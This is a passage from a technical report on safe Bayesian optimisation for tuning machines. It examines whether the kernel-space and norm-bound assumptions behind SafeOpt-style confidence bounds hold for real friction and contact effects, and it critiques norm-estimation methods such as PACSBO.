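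If the engineer is 95% sure of the three claims, the overall chance of safety is at least 0.95 × 0.99, or 94.05%. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises this bound only to 94.99% and widens the intervals. The 95%, which is the engineer's own judgement, limits the bound far more than δ does.

A false assumption also persists, unlike an unlucky draw of noise. For example, a jump in the friction force will still be there in the next session, and probably in every other machine of the same design.

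### Which functions have a finite norm?

Kanagawa and colleagues explain that for a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν and d adjustable gains, the RKHS is a Sobolev space of order ν + d/2. When the order is a whole number, this space contains the functions whose derivatives up to that order have a finite integral when squared. The derivatives may be undefined at isolated points. The length scale affects a function's norm but not whether the function belongs to the space.

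With one gain and ν = 1/2, the order is 1, and the norm on a range from a to b has an explicit form:

‖f‖² = (1/2ℓ) ∫ f² + (ℓ/2) ∫ (f′)² + (f(a)² + f(b)²)/2.

For f(x) = |x| between −1 and 1 with ℓ = 1, this gives a norm of 1.53, so a kink is no problem. A jump is excluded because the slope there is infinite. In fact none of the kernels in this report allows jumps, because a function in the RKHS of a kernel with k(x, x) = 1 satisfies

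|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ √(2 − 2k(x, x′)),

and the right-hand side goes to zero as the two inputs approach each other.

Machines have both jumps and kinks. Dry friction opposes motion with a roughly constant force, so the force jumps when the velocity changes sign. The contact force on a robot's foot is zero until the foot touches the ground and then rises, which makes a kink. The table shows the smallest norm a function can have if it matches exact measurements around a jump or a kink, with ℓ = 1. The jump has two measurements, −1 and 1, and the kink has three measurements of |x|, one of them at zero.

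| Kernel | Jump, inputs 0.1 apart | Jump, 0.001 apart | Kink, 0.1 apart | Kink, 0.001 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 4.6 | 45 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | 12 | 1,155 | 1.9 | 17 |
| Squared exponential | 20 | 2,000 | 14 | 1,414 |

If the numbers grow without limit as the inputs get closer together, the function is outside the space. When an algorithm such as SafeOpt works on a finite list of candidates, every function on that list has a finite norm under these kernels, so the second claim is automatically true, but the difficulty moves to the third claim. With candidates 0.001 apart, a friction jump needs B = 2,000 under the squared exponential kernel, which makes the confidence bound too wide to be useful.

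The condition gets stricter with more gains, since the order is ν + d/2. A crease along a line, such as |x₁| as a function of two gains, belongs only to Sobolev spaces of order below 3/2. With two gains, even the roughest common Matérn kernel has order 3/2, so it excludes the crease. Proofs about learning can also require more smoothness. To show that their algorithm finishes in finite time, Vignola and colleagues assume that γ_t³ grows more slowly than t. With the Matérn growth rate, this requires ν to be larger than d. A system with six state and action variables then needs a Sobolev order above nine, a strong assumption for a machine with joints and contacts.

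### The squared exponential space

The space of the squared exponential kernel is much smaller. Kanagawa and colleagues give its norm in terms of F(ω), the size of the component of f at frequency ω:

‖f‖² = c ∫ |F(ω)|² exp(ℓ²ω²/2) dω,

where c depends on ℓ. The exponential penalises high frequencies so heavily that functions in the space are analytic, which means that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. If such a function is constant on one interval, it is constant on the whole line. But a finite norm also requires the square of f to have a finite integral over the whole line, and a non-zero constant fails this test.

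The space therefore contains no constant function except zero, even over a short range of gains, so a machine that performed equally well at every gain would violate the assumption behind the most common kernel in the field. By the same argument, the space contains no straight lines and no function with a flat stretch, such as the response of an actuator that saturates or a valve with a dead zone.

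A benchmark in the 2021 paper by Fiedler and colleagues adapts a predictive-control example from earlier work, a mass on a spring with an unknown friction term. The original used a Stribeck curve, a standard friction model in which the force first falls and then rises with sliding speed. Fiedler and colleagues replaced it with a synthetic function of norm 2 from the space of a squared exponential kernel, and used the same kernel for learning. After 100 measurements, the controller could use a much larger part of the state space than before, with a guarantee at δ = 0.001. This shows that the method works when the unknown function lies in the assumed space, but not that real friction does.

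### Close to everything without containing it

These exclusions matter because a bound on the norm has to hold for f itself. Functions in the squared exponential space can approximate every continuous function on an interval as closely as anyone likes, but if f is outside the space, their norms grow without limit as the approximations improve. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) uses the standard criterion that f belongs to the space only if one fixed number limits the norm of the smoothest function through f's values at any finite set of inputs.

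How much this matters depends on how fast the norms grow. The constant function 1 is an easy case because, with ℓ = 1, the bell curve exp(−x²/200) has norm 2.7 and stays within 0.005 of 1 for all x between −1 and 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, an engineer would need hundreds of runs to distinguish the two functions.

A kink is much harder to approximate. Getting within ε of |x| requires a norm that grows faster than any power of 1/ε. No continuous function approximates a jump well, because its error somewhere nearby must be at least half the height of the jump. Wenzel and colleagues call the squared exponential space "rather small", describe this as a practical problem, and leave the kernel out of their method.

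An engineer who knows about a troublesome feature can put it into the prior model, so that the assumption applies only to the remaining error. A constant can also be handled through the kernel, because adding the same positive number to every kernel value adds constant functions to the space. Dry friction is harder to handle because the engineer knows that the jump is at zero velocity but rarely knows its exact height. If the model's height is wrong by 10%, the error still contains a jump of 10% of the true height.

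### Draws from the prior fail the test

A GP prior with the same kernel does not justify the assumption, because its draws lie outside the RKHS, as noted earlier. This follows from the criterion of Wenzel and colleagues. Let f_N be the column of one draw's exact values at N different inputs. The smoothest function through these values has squared norm f_NᵀK_N⁻¹f_N. Because K_N is the covariance matrix of the values, this squared norm is the sum of the squares of N independent standard normal variables, and its mean is N. It grows without limit as inputs are added, so the draw has no finite RKHS norm.

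*Scale estimation and rate-unbiasedness for Gaussian processes under smoothness misspecification* (2021) gives a more general test, Driscoll's theorem (1973), for whether draws from one kernel's GP lie in another kernel's RKHS. The probability that they do is always either zero or one.

The effect is visible with little data. If B = 2, the squared norm can't exceed 4. Ten exact values from a draw from the prior are consistent with this bound about 5% of the time, and twenty values about once in 20,000 draws. An engineer can't set B to the norm that covers 95% of the prior, because no finite norm covers even 1% of it.

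Draws from a Gaussian process sometimes lie in the RKHS of a rougher kernel. For Matérn kernels, draws are less smooth than functions in the kernel's own RKHS by slightly more than d/2 Sobolev orders. With one gain (d = 1), draws from the ν = 3/2 process lie in the RKHS of the ν = 1/2 kernel. With three gains (d = 3), they are too rough for the RKHS of any Matérn kernel. Guarantees that assume the function is drawn from the prior (discussed later) therefore need their own proofs.

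### A length scale that is too long

An engineer who has chosen the right family of kernels still has to choose a length scale. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues tested a bad choice by generating 50 functions of norm 2 from the function space of the squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.2, then fitting GPs with length scale 0.5. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 50 measurements, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, and counted the data sets for which the bound failed at one or more inputs.

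| δ | Failures allowed per function | Average β | Functions that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 3.88 | 2 of 50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.16 | 6 of 50 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 4.41 | 12 of 50 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 4.64 | 13 of 50 |

More functions exceed the allowance further down the table because the allowance shrinks a thousandfold while β grows by only a fifth. Choosing a smaller δ therefore gives very little protection to an engineer who doubts the kernel. The wrong kernel also lowers β, because its longer length scale makes the measurements look more redundant and so reduces the log determinant. At δ = 0.1, β averaged 4.20 with a GP length scale of 0.2, higher than with the longer one.

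In this test the second and third claims are both false. A bump with length scale 0.2 has norm 1 under a kernel with the same length scale, but the exponential in the Fourier formula makes its norm infinite under a kernel with length scale 0.5. This happens whenever the bump's length scale is less than 0.71 times the kernel's.

The failures also depended on how Fiedler and colleagues generated the functions. The counts in the table are for random combinations of an orthonormal basis, which produce sharper turns. When they instead used random sums of kernel functions, with the same norm and the same wrong length scale, they found no function that exceeded its limit, so this test alone would have made the wrong length scale seem harmless.

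Their robust bound, whose width depends on the measured values, is meant for such cases. It assumes that the true and chosen kernels never differ by more than a known amount, which is about 0.59 for these two length scales. Every function stayed inside its interval in every repetition, but the intervals were about 95 wide on average, even though the functions' values always lie between −2 and 2.

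Most of that width comes from the proof. Comparing predictions under the two kernels requires a bound on the difference between two inverse matrices. The proof uses the sum of their sizes, which doesn't vanish when the kernels are identical. In the earlier example of ten runs at one gain, with results averaging 1.5 and exactly the right kernel, the robust formula gives more than ±3,000, while the ordinary bound gives ±0.19. Fiedler and colleagues called for less conservative robustness results.

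### Is a short length scale always safe?

The usual advice, when in doubt, is to choose a length scale that is too short, because a shorter one allows more complicated functions. Proposition 4 of the same paper makes this precise: the theorem holds unchanged, with the same B, if the engineer uses a length scale ℓ shorter than the true length scale ℓ̃.

The space with the shorter length scale does contain the other one, but the norms are not the same. A function that equals 1 at two gains half a unit apart needs a norm of at least 1.12 if the length scale is 0.5, and at least 1.38 if it is 0.2. The kernel with the short length scale treats the two values as nearly unrelated, so holding the function up at both gains costs almost twice as much in squared norm as holding it up at one. The Fourier formula gives the general rule for d gains:

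‖f‖_ℓ ≤ (ℓ̃/ℓ)^(d/2) ‖f‖_ℓ̃,

where the subscripts show which length scale defines the norm. Slowly varying functions come close to this limit. The proof of Proposition 4 requires that the norm never increases, which is impossible for two different kernels with k(x, x) = 1.

The proposition also fails with three gains. Suppose the true performance is exp(−‖x‖²/200), a bump with length scale 10 and norm 1 in the function space for that length scale. The engineer assumes ℓ = 1 and B = 1, and measures without noise at the eight corners of a cube of side 1 centred at zero. All eight results are 0.996. At the centre, the GP predicts 1.32 because the bumps that make up the prediction overlap there, and its standard deviation is 0.30. Without noise β equals B, so the interval runs from 1.02 to 1.62. The true value is 1, so even the lower bound overstates the performance, which is the dangerous direction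 of error.

Fiedler and colleagues found no failures when they tested a short length scale (0.2 instead of 0.5). That test used one gain and noisy data, and the bound had enough slack to cover an increase in the norm of at most 58%.

The remedy is to increase B. The same calculation for the Matérn kernels shows how much is enough when the length scale is wrong by a factor q:

| Kernel | Length scale too short | Length scale too long |
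|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | multiply B by q^(d/2) | no factor is enough |
| Matérn | multiply B by q^(d/2) | multiply B by q^ν |

The right-hand column gives a strong reason to use Matérn kernels. If the length scale is 2.5 times too long and ν = 3/2, the guarantee still holds with B about four times as large. Under the squared exponential kernel, the same mistake can leave f with no finite norm. With six gains, however, even using half the correct length scale can require B to be eight times as large. Fiedler and colleagues also warn against using their result to justify a very short length scale, because it concerns only whether the interval is valid, not how wide it is.

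### Fitting the kernel to the data

Most software avoids the choice by estimating the length scale from the measurements, usually by maximising the likelihood, which is the probability density that the GP gives to the observed results. The theorems don't cover this or the alternative of averaging over a prior on the length scale, and Fiedler and colleagues call the problem an important open question. In the betting proof, the gambler must use the kernel to spread the stake over functions before the first trial, which is impossible if the kernel depends on later noise.

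Safe exploration makes the practical problem worse because the first trials are close together. Suppose the first two results are both 1.5. The likelihood then rises as the length scale grows, wherever the two trials took place, and in the limit the GP treats the function as constant. With λ = 0.01, B = 2 and δ = 0.01, its standard deviation is 0.07 and the proved bound is about ±0.41 at every gain. With a threshold of zero, SafeOpt would certify every gain as safe after two trials. A cap on the length scale prevents this, but the bound then depends on the cap as an assumption about the function.

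One valid approach is to estimate the kernel from separate data, such as runs on a simulator or a spare machine, then fix it and start the GP with no data. The theorem then applies to the new measurements because the kernel doesn't depend on their noise. We must still assume that f lies in the chosen space with norm at most B.

### Allowing for functions that are only close to the space

If no reasonable space contains f, the engineer can assume something weaker. Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, suppose that some function f* in the space has norm at most B and stays within ε of f at every input. Their multiplier contains an extra term that grows with the amount of data:

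β_t + ε √(t/λ).

Apart from noise, each result differs from what f* would have produced by at most ε. The prediction is a weighted sum of the results with weights h_i(x), so these differences shift it by at most ε√t · ‖h(x)‖. As shown earlier, ‖h(x)‖ is at most σ_t(x)/√λ. The corrected interval contains f*, so a safety check on f has to add another ε.

For the constant function above, ε = 0.005 and B = 2.7 are enough. After ten runs with λ = 0.01, the correction adds only 0.16 to the multiplier, so excluding constants from the function space does little harm in a short session. A friction jump from −1 to 1 has ε of at least 1, so the correction adds at least 32 after ten runs and at least 316 after a thousand.

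Near a gain that the engineer has measured many times, σ_t falls about as fast as √t grows, so the correction adds only about ε to the bound. Far from the data, σ_t stays near 1, so the correction keeps growing even though the prediction there hardly depends on the results. An engineer who has the data can avoid this by directly calculating the largest possible shift in the prediction, ε Σ_i |h_i(x)|. For the ten runs at one gain, the sum never exceeds 1, so the bound widens by at most 2ε in total at any x.

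The largest value of such a sum over all inputs plays the role of a Lebesgue constant in approximation theory. Maran and Szepesvári study how it grows in the limit of many inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution. General arguments bound it only by the square root of the number of directions the data can resolve, but Maran and Szepesvári prove that it grows just logarithmically for some one-dimensional kernels, including periodic versions of the Matérn kernels. Their result doesn't automatically cover the ordinary Matérn and squared exponential kernels on an interval, though a periodic version with a long period is nearly identical to them over the range of interest.

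For adaptive sampling, Maran and Szepesvári divide the inputs into regions that shrink as data accumulate, and fit a separate GP in each. Over n rounds, the misspecification then adds about nε to a search algorithm's total regret, up to logarithmic factors. In the best earlier guarantee, this term was larger by a factor of √γ_n. Their algorithm has no safety constraint. It also needs ε as an input, so the engineer has to know how far the true function is from the function space, as well as the norm of the nearby function f*.

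## Can the norm of an unknown function be bounded from knowledge or data?

Every guarantee so far needs the norm bound B, although much of kernel learning theory does not. Proofs of how fast a support vector machine learns, for example, assume that the target function lies in a suitable space, but the algorithm never uses the function's norm. A safety check needs a numerical value for B because it has to compute an interval. Fiedler and colleagues argued in 2024 that, outside trivial cases, nobody can currently derive this value from realistic assumptions.

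### What an engineer would have to know

Engineers often know the range of performance values and roughly how steeply performance can change with the gain. Under the squared exponential kernel, knowing these does little to bound the norm. In the Fourier formula given earlier, a component of frequency ω contributes to the norm in proportion to its size times exp(ℓ²ω²/4). For ℓ = 1, this factor is about 2.7 at ω = 2, 55 at ω = 4 and 8,100 at ω = 6. The component's slope grows only in proportion to ω, so it triples between ω = 2 and ω = 6.

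Suppose performance follows a broad bell curve with a ripple on top, f(x) = exp(−x²/18)(1 + 0.2 cos ωx). The table gives the norm of f under two kernels with ℓ = 1.

| Ripple | Length of one ripple | Steepest slope of ripple | Norm, squared exponential | Norm, Matérn ν = 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| ω = 2 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| ω = 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| ω = 6 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2,875 | 3.2 |

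The three rippled functions never differ from each other by more than 0.4. To choose B under the squared exponential kernel, the engineer would need to know the frequency of the ripples, and a small error in it changes B by a factor of 200. B is much less sensitive to the frequency under the Matérn kernel, where the factor is 1 + ω²/3, which is only 13 at ω = 6.

Ordinary knowledge does give a valid B in the simple case of one gain and the roughest Matérn kernel (ν = 1/2), where the norm depends only on the function's values and slope, through the formula given earlier. If the range of gains is ten length scales wide, and performance and its slope per length scale both stay between −2 and 2, then the norm is at most √44, or about 6.6. But the resulting error bound is much looser than the engineer's knowledge allows. At a distance of 0.1 length scales from an exact measurement, it allows an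 error of 2.8, while the slope limit alone shows that f can have changed by at most 0.2. Using the slope limit directly is therefore a serious alternative (discussed later).

With smoother kernels or more gains, the norm involves higher derivatives, which engineers rarely know anything about. Fiedler and colleagues review the other known expressions for the norm, including limits of finite interpolation problems and weighted sums over a basis that the kernel generates. They find these helpful for intuition and theory, but know of no practical case where someone used one to get a numerical bound from realistic knowledge.

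### Why data give only a lower bound

If knowledge doesn't provide B, measurements might seem the obvious place to look. Suppose the engineer has exact values of f at gains x_1, …, x_n. Let s be the smoothest function through them, which is the GP's prediction without noise and a weighted sum of the kernel functions k(·, x_i). The difference d = f − s is zero at every gain tried. Since the inner product of d with k(·, x_i) is d(x_i), it is zero for every i, and so d is orthogonal to s. Therefore

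‖f‖² = ‖s‖² + ‖d‖².

The engineer can compute ‖s‖, which is never larger than ‖f‖. But the data don't bound ‖d‖, because d is zero at every gain tried. Adding a multiple of a function that is zero at all those gains leaves the data unchanged and can make the norm arbitrarily large.

Take a single exact result, f(0) = 1.5, with a squared exponential kernel and ℓ = 1. The smoothest candidate is 1.5k(·, 0), with norm 1.5. The function

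1.5k(·, 0) − 5[k(·, 1) − 0.607k(·, 0)]

gives the same result at x = 0 but has norm 4.2, and its value at x = 1 is −2.25 instead of 0.91. With a safety threshold of zero, the gain x = 1 is safe for one of these functions and dangerous for the other.

Data can therefore refute a value of B, as two conflicting measurements did in an earlier example, but never confirm it. If ‖s‖ is 1.5, the data are consistent with B = 2, but the unknown function's norm could still be greater than 2.

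Noise makes it harder even to refute a proposed bound. If f is zero everywhere and the engineer measures it at two gains 0.1 apart, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the smoothest function through the two results typically has a norm of about 1.4. At gains 0.01 apart, the norm is about 14, all of it due to noise. If the noise has a known maximum size, the engineer can instead find the smallest norm among functions that pass within that distance of every result. The true function is one of them, so this smallest norm is again a valid lower bound.

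### Guessing too low and guessing too high

Fiedler and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong B on their main example function, which has norm 10. With a correct B, SafeOpt had searched this function without trying any unsafe inputs. When they set B = 2.5 and changed nothing else, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe input in 1,338 of 10,000 runs, whereas δ = 0.01 would allow 100. These failures occurred even though SafeOpt had a valid bound on the function's slope.

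An error of a factor of four is easy to make. In the ripple table, an engineer who expected ω = 2 when the true value was ω = 4 would misjudge the norm by a factor of nine.

Setting B very large doesn't solve the problem, because it can stop the search. Suppose again that the exact result at x = 0 is 1.5 and the threshold is zero. SafeOpt's direct rule certifies a gain at distance r only if 1.5k(r, 0) is at least B√(1 − k(r, 0)²). For large B, this limits the first step to about 1.5/B length scales, which is 0.15 for B = 10 and 0.0005 for B = 2,875. If the candidate gains are further apart than that, SafeOpt never tries a second one. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) shows a run with B at five times the true norm in which no input passes the safety test.

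Fiedler and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that nobody knows what counts as a cautious value of B. For the rippled function, B = 20 is cautious at ω = 4 but far too low at ω = 6.

### Multiplying the lower bound by a safety factor

The simplest estimator multiplies ‖s‖ by a factor greater than 1. Jang, Chang and colleagues (2026) suggest this as one practical option in *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees*. Their controller learns an inverse model, a function that gives the input needed to bring the system's output to a chosen value, and their guarantee needs a bound on that function's norm. They describe finding a reliable bound that is not too conservative as an open problem, and they give no rule for choosing the factor.

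Their examples don't show how to bound an unknown norm. In the first, the inverse model is exactly one kernel function, so its norm is known to be 1. For an inverted pendulum, they state no norm bound and set the error function by hand, assuming that a deviation from recorded data grows by a factor of at most 1.005 per step. The theorem's formula gives a factor of more than 2.9 for that pendulum.

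The extra assumption here is that the data already account for a known fraction of the norm. This can fail if, for example, the engineer measures the rippled function with ω = 6, without noise, at x = 0 and at every whole number of ripples from there across the whole range. Every measurement then falls on a crest, so the data exactly match a smooth bell curve of height 1.2. The interpolant's norm is 1.8, while the true norm is 2,875.

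With a safety factor of 2, B is 3.5. Halfway between the first two crests, the GP predicts 1.18 with σ = 0.09, so the interval's lower end is 0.86, which is above the true value of 0.79. A factor of 2.5 would have made this interval wide enough, even though B would still have been about 650 times too small. A safety factor can therefore make an interval wide enough even when the assumption ‖f‖ ≤ B is false, but then the theorem doesn't explain why it works.

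In safe exploration, the weakness is greatest at the start. After one exact measurement, the interpolant's norm is the absolute value of that measurement, so the estimate is twice that value whether the function is smooth or jagged.

### PACSBO: comparing the data with random functions

A more elaborate estimator tries to learn from data how much of the norm is still hidden. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, built one into a version of SafeOpt. In each round it works as follows:

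1. It computes the norm of the GP's prediction and a measure of how densely the machine has sampled the range, based on the integral of σ_t².
2. A small neural network turns the history of these two numbers into a guess at ‖f‖. Its training data come from SafeOpt runs on artificial functions with known norms.
3. The algorithm draws random functions that fit the measurements up to noise. Each is a sum of 100 kernel functions, some centred at the tried gains and the rest at random places, with random coefficients between −ᾱ and ᾱ.
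4. It accepts the guess if it exceeds the random functions' average norm plus a margin for having drawn only finitely many. If the guess keeps failing this check, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor.

An accepted guess is guaranteed to be at least ‖f‖ with 90% probability, assuming that ‖f‖ is no larger than the average norm of all the random functions the algorithm might draw.

That assumption depends heavily on ᾱ. If the noise is negligible, the orthogonality argument above also applies to the random functions. Fitting the data fixes the part s, and the random coefficients determine the rest. The average squared norm is then

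‖s‖² + (ᾱ²/3) Σ_j σ²(z_j),

where the z_j are the random centres and σ is the noise-free standard deviation. The data supply the first term. The second is the allowance for what the data have not revealed, and its size comes from the designer's choice of ᾱ and of the number of kernel functions. With ᾱ = 1 and no data, the formula gives a typical norm of √(100/3), or 5.8. In an example with a true norm of 1, the algorithm accepted guesses above 5.71 after 5 measurements, above 2.96 after 20 and above 1.71 after 50. So the estimate does tighten with data, but it starts from a number that somebody chose.

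Tokmak and colleagues compared PACSBO with SafeOpt on functions of norm 2. PACSBO explored faster when SafeOpt used B = 10. In another test, they deliberately made both algorithms too optimistic, with B = 0.4 for SafeOpt and ᾱ = 0.04 for PACSBO. Only SafeOpt tried unsafe inputs. With ᾱ = 0.04, however, the random part has a typical norm of only 0.23, so the check in step 4 could add almost nothing to the lower bound. The protection must have come from the neural network, which the guarantee doesn't cover. They acknowledge that the guarantee becomes uninformative when ᾱ is too small, and that a large true norm combined with few measurements can violate the assumption.

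PACSBO also tuned two settings of a real Furuta pendulum (a pendulum on a rotating arm) with no failures in 15 samples. But the 2024 theorem concerns a single estimate of the norm, so it doesn't prove that the whole search is safe.

### The 2025 successor

Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 algorithm, which has a safety theorem, replaces the average of the random norms with a high percentile. In each round, it draws 1,000 random functions that fit the data, discards the nearly 80 with the largest norms, and uses the largest remaining norm as B_t. A neural network can raise this value but not lower it.

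The theorem assumes that, given the data, ‖f‖ and the random functions' norms are independent draws from the same distribution. If so, then with 99% confidence over the choice of random functions, B_t is at least ‖f‖ with probability 90%. With δ = 0.01 for the noise, the stated probability of safety is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This is much weaker than the 99% that SafeOpt guarantees when B is right.

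Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption puts them essentially in the Bayesian setting, because the random functions amount to a prior. They argue that choosing B in advance also restricts the possible functions, without using any data. That is a fair point, but the 90% figure is then only an average over hypothetical machines.

The extension to all rounds at once has a gap. The proof takes the first round in which B_t is too low and applies a guarantee that holds only for a round fixed in advance. The method also keeps the smallest estimate found so far. If each estimate has a 10% chance of being too low, the smallest of twenty can be too low much more often. Under the same assumption, the engineer could repair this by dividing the 10% among the rounds. For a session of twenty runs, that would take about 2,000 random functions per round.

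Keeping the smallest estimate also prevents B_t from rising if a later measurement reveals a sharp change and raises the lower bound ‖s‖ above it. The printed pseudocode instead keeps the larger value, which can't be intended because B_t starts at B_0 = ∞ and would stay there. An engineer using the method should at least make sure that B_t never falls below a valid lower bound.

The printed formula for β is correct for a GP whose nominal noise variance is the noise constant σ, but the paper's GP uses σ². With σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the printed formula gives a noise allowance of 0.37 after one run, while the thesis's formula gives 4.29 for the paper's GP.

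In the main numerical test, Tokmak and colleagues generated 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10 and sampled them at random inputs. The method underestimated the norm for two of them, or 1%, well within the allowed 10%. But the test functions were random sums of kernel functions, much like those the algorithm draws for comparison. The comparison functions have 500 terms with coefficients between −1 and 1, so their typical norm before any data is taken into account is √(500/3), or about 12.9, already above the largest norm in the test. A function with norm 50 and few measurements would have been a harder test.

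The results of the full search are more encouraging. On a function of norm 5, SafeOpt with B = 25 failed to find the maximum within the available rounds, and with B = 1 it tried unsafe inputs. The new algorithm found the maximum safely. It also stayed safe while adjusting pretrained controllers with one to eight adjustable parameters for six simulated machines, and during 30 rounds on a real Furuta pendulum. These results are good for a heuristic but far too few to establish a failure rate near 1%.

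### Local norms

Both algorithms also estimate the norm separately on parts of the range. The norm of f on a region is the smallest norm of any function in the space that agrees with f there, so it can't exceed the norm on the whole range. The algorithms do this because f is often roughest in the unsafe part of the range, where a controller becomes unstable, and the machine never needs to go there.

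The norm can be much smaller on part of the domain than on the whole. For example, if performance is 1 at every gain from 0 to 1 and then falls to −4 by a gain of 1.1, its norm under the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 and ℓ = 1 is 1.2 on the flat part and 11.6 with the fall included.

PACSBO uses three nested regions: the smallest convex region containing all the samples, that region enlarged by 10%, and the whole range. Its successor places several cubes of increasing width around every sample and lays a separate grid of candidates in each cube. Tokmak and colleagues credit these separate grids for its progress on the simulated machines with six and eight parameters, where SafeOpt's coarse grid allowed hardly any exploration.

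For safety, the norm is hardest to estimate at the edge of the safe set. To expand the set, the algorithm needs a region that contains the next gain as well as the old ones. In the example, the function has a small norm on a region ending at x = 1, but the algorithm can't use that region to certify a new gain. A region ending at x = 1.1 contains the fall, which none of the measurements so far indicate. The algorithm also has to estimate the norm on many regions, about 90 after 30 runs with three cubes per sample, and an estimate that is too low on any one of them can admit an unsafe gain.

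Strictly speaking, using a local norm gains nothing under the squared exponential kernel, because the values of f on any interval determine it everywhere, so the local norm equals the global one. Both papers use a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 for their main experiments, which avoids this problem.

### Extrapolating from how fast the norm converges

Wenzel and colleagues give the best theoretical justification for estimating the norm. They measure f without noise on a series of ever finer grids and track how ‖s‖ grows. By the orthogonality formula, ‖s‖² falls short of ‖f‖² by ‖f − s‖². If f is somewhat smoother than membership in the space requires, this shortfall shrinks like a power of the grid spacing h. They prove that the rate of shrinkage and the extra smoothness determine each other.

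Their first method fits the curve c₁ − c₂h^b to the squared norms and takes √c₁ as the estimate of ‖f‖. If the squared norms at spacings 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 were 3.6, 3.8 and 3.9, the fitted limit c₁ would be 4 and the estimate would be 2. The second method, which is meant to give an upper bound, measures how much the interpolant changes from each grid to the next, fits a power of h to those changes, and uses the fit to bound the sum of the changes on all finer grids.

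Both methods were very accurate on functions whose norms can be calculated exactly. For |x| between −1 and 1 with the roughest Matérn kernel, the true norm is 1.52752, and the two estimates were 1.52753 and 1.52757. For sin(2πx) with the same kernel, the second method's estimate was 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880, although the paper states that this method always gave an upper bound. An error that small would do no harm, but it confirms that the method offers no guarantee on finite data. Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge this, comparing the method to using the central limit theorem with a finite sample. Both methods would miss a feature narrower than the finest grid spacing.

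They also tried the first method on a controller for a simulated chemical reactor. The controller solves an optimisation problem at every step, and the aim is to replace it with a fast approximation whose error is known. The estimated norm was 46. With an interpolant built from 50 random points, the error bound held at all 10,000 grid points they checked. This is only weak evidence for the estimate, because the bound covers the worst function of norm 46, and a considerably smaller B would have passed the same check for most functions.

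The method suits this kind of problem because the "unknown" function is a computer program that anyone can evaluate exactly, at any input and without risk, none of which is possible with a machine under test. The experiments used up to 513 points for functions of one variable and 6,561 for functions of two, while a typical tuning session has a few dozen runs. Noise would ruin the extrapolation, because the norm of an interpolant through noisy results keeps growing as the grid gets finer. Wenzel and colleagues list noisy and restricted measurements as future work, along with the squared exponential kernel, for which the theory of convergence rates is incomplete.

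### Estimating the norm before exploring

Fiedler and colleagues object that estimating a slope limit requires measurements, which must themselves already be safe. The same objection applies to estimating a norm. SafeOpt has no separate phase for collecting these measurements. The random-function methods are the only ones here designed to run during exploration, and they avoid the problem by starting from an assumed distribution of functions.

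A simulator offers a better starting point in some cases. If it is deterministic, the engineer can sample it densely without noise or danger, which is exactly what Wenzel and colleagues' methods need. The result is the norm of the simulated performance f_sim, and the triangle inequality then gives

‖f‖ ≤ ‖f_sim‖ + ‖f − f_sim‖.

It is usually better to use f_sim as the prior model, so that B has to cover only the last term.

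The engineer still has to bound that term, and a simulator that is accurate at every gain may not be enough. Suppose the simulator reproduces the bell curve perfectly but omits the ripple with ω = 6. Simulated and real performance then never differ by more than 0.2. The difference has norm 2.8 under the Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, which is a workable value of B, but its norm is still 2,875 under the squared exponential kernel.

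## How much do newer bounds gain while keeping the same assumptions?

After choosing a kernel and a value of B, an engineer can still choose among several bounds. The bounds below all assume that f lies in the kernel's RKHS with norm at most B, so none helps if B is wrong. They differ in what they assume about the noise and in how much of the data they use.

We can compare the bounds using the earlier example of ten runs at one gain, x = 0. The results average 1.5, the threshold is h = 0, and as before ℓ = 1, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, B = 2 and δ = 0.01. Under the thesis's bound, SafeOpt's direct rule certifies gains from −0.24 to 0.24. If the engineer knew that f(0) was exactly 1.5, the norm bound would allow gains from −0.91 to 0.91. More runs at x = 0 could never widen the range beyond that.

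### Keeping the actual determinant

Fiedler and colleagues made the simplest improvement in 2021 by keeping the log determinant of the actual data instead of replacing it with γ_t. With γ_10 in the formula, the certified range in the example would be only ±0.15.

In their tests with the correct kernel, no interval failed. After 50 measurements, β averaged 4.20 at δ = 0.1 and 4.88 at δ = 0.0001 with the squared exponential kernel, and 4.33 and 4.98 with the Matérn kernel. They note that these values are close to the constants people choose by hand.

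That comparison is slightly too favourable because the 2021 formula contains the error described earlier. The published values match the corrected formula only if λ = 1, which is four times the true noise variance. With λ set to the true variance of 0.25, the corrected formula gives β ≈ 7.5 at δ = 0.1.

The same caution applies to their control example, a mass on a spring with an unknown friction term. The controller has to keep both state variables between −10 and 10 with an input of at most 3, and it plans nine steps ahead. Before learning, the friction term is known only to lie within ±7. Fiedler and colleagues put the learned interval into an existing robust controller, left the controller unchanged, and concluded that it kept its guarantees on constraints and stability with probability 99.9%. The noise in this example has standard deviation 0.01. If λ is the matching variance, the printed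 formula gives a β of about 2.1 and the corrected one about 20. The corrected β would make the learned interval about ten times wider, though probably still much narrower than ±7 where data are plentiful.

### Betting on the results instead of the noise

In the proof of the thesis's bound, a gambler bets on the noise. Flynn and Reeb (2024), in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, have the gambler forecast the results. Before each run the gambler names a number g_s, and after it the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

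exp( [(y_s − f(x_s))² − (y_s − g_s)²] / (2R²) ).

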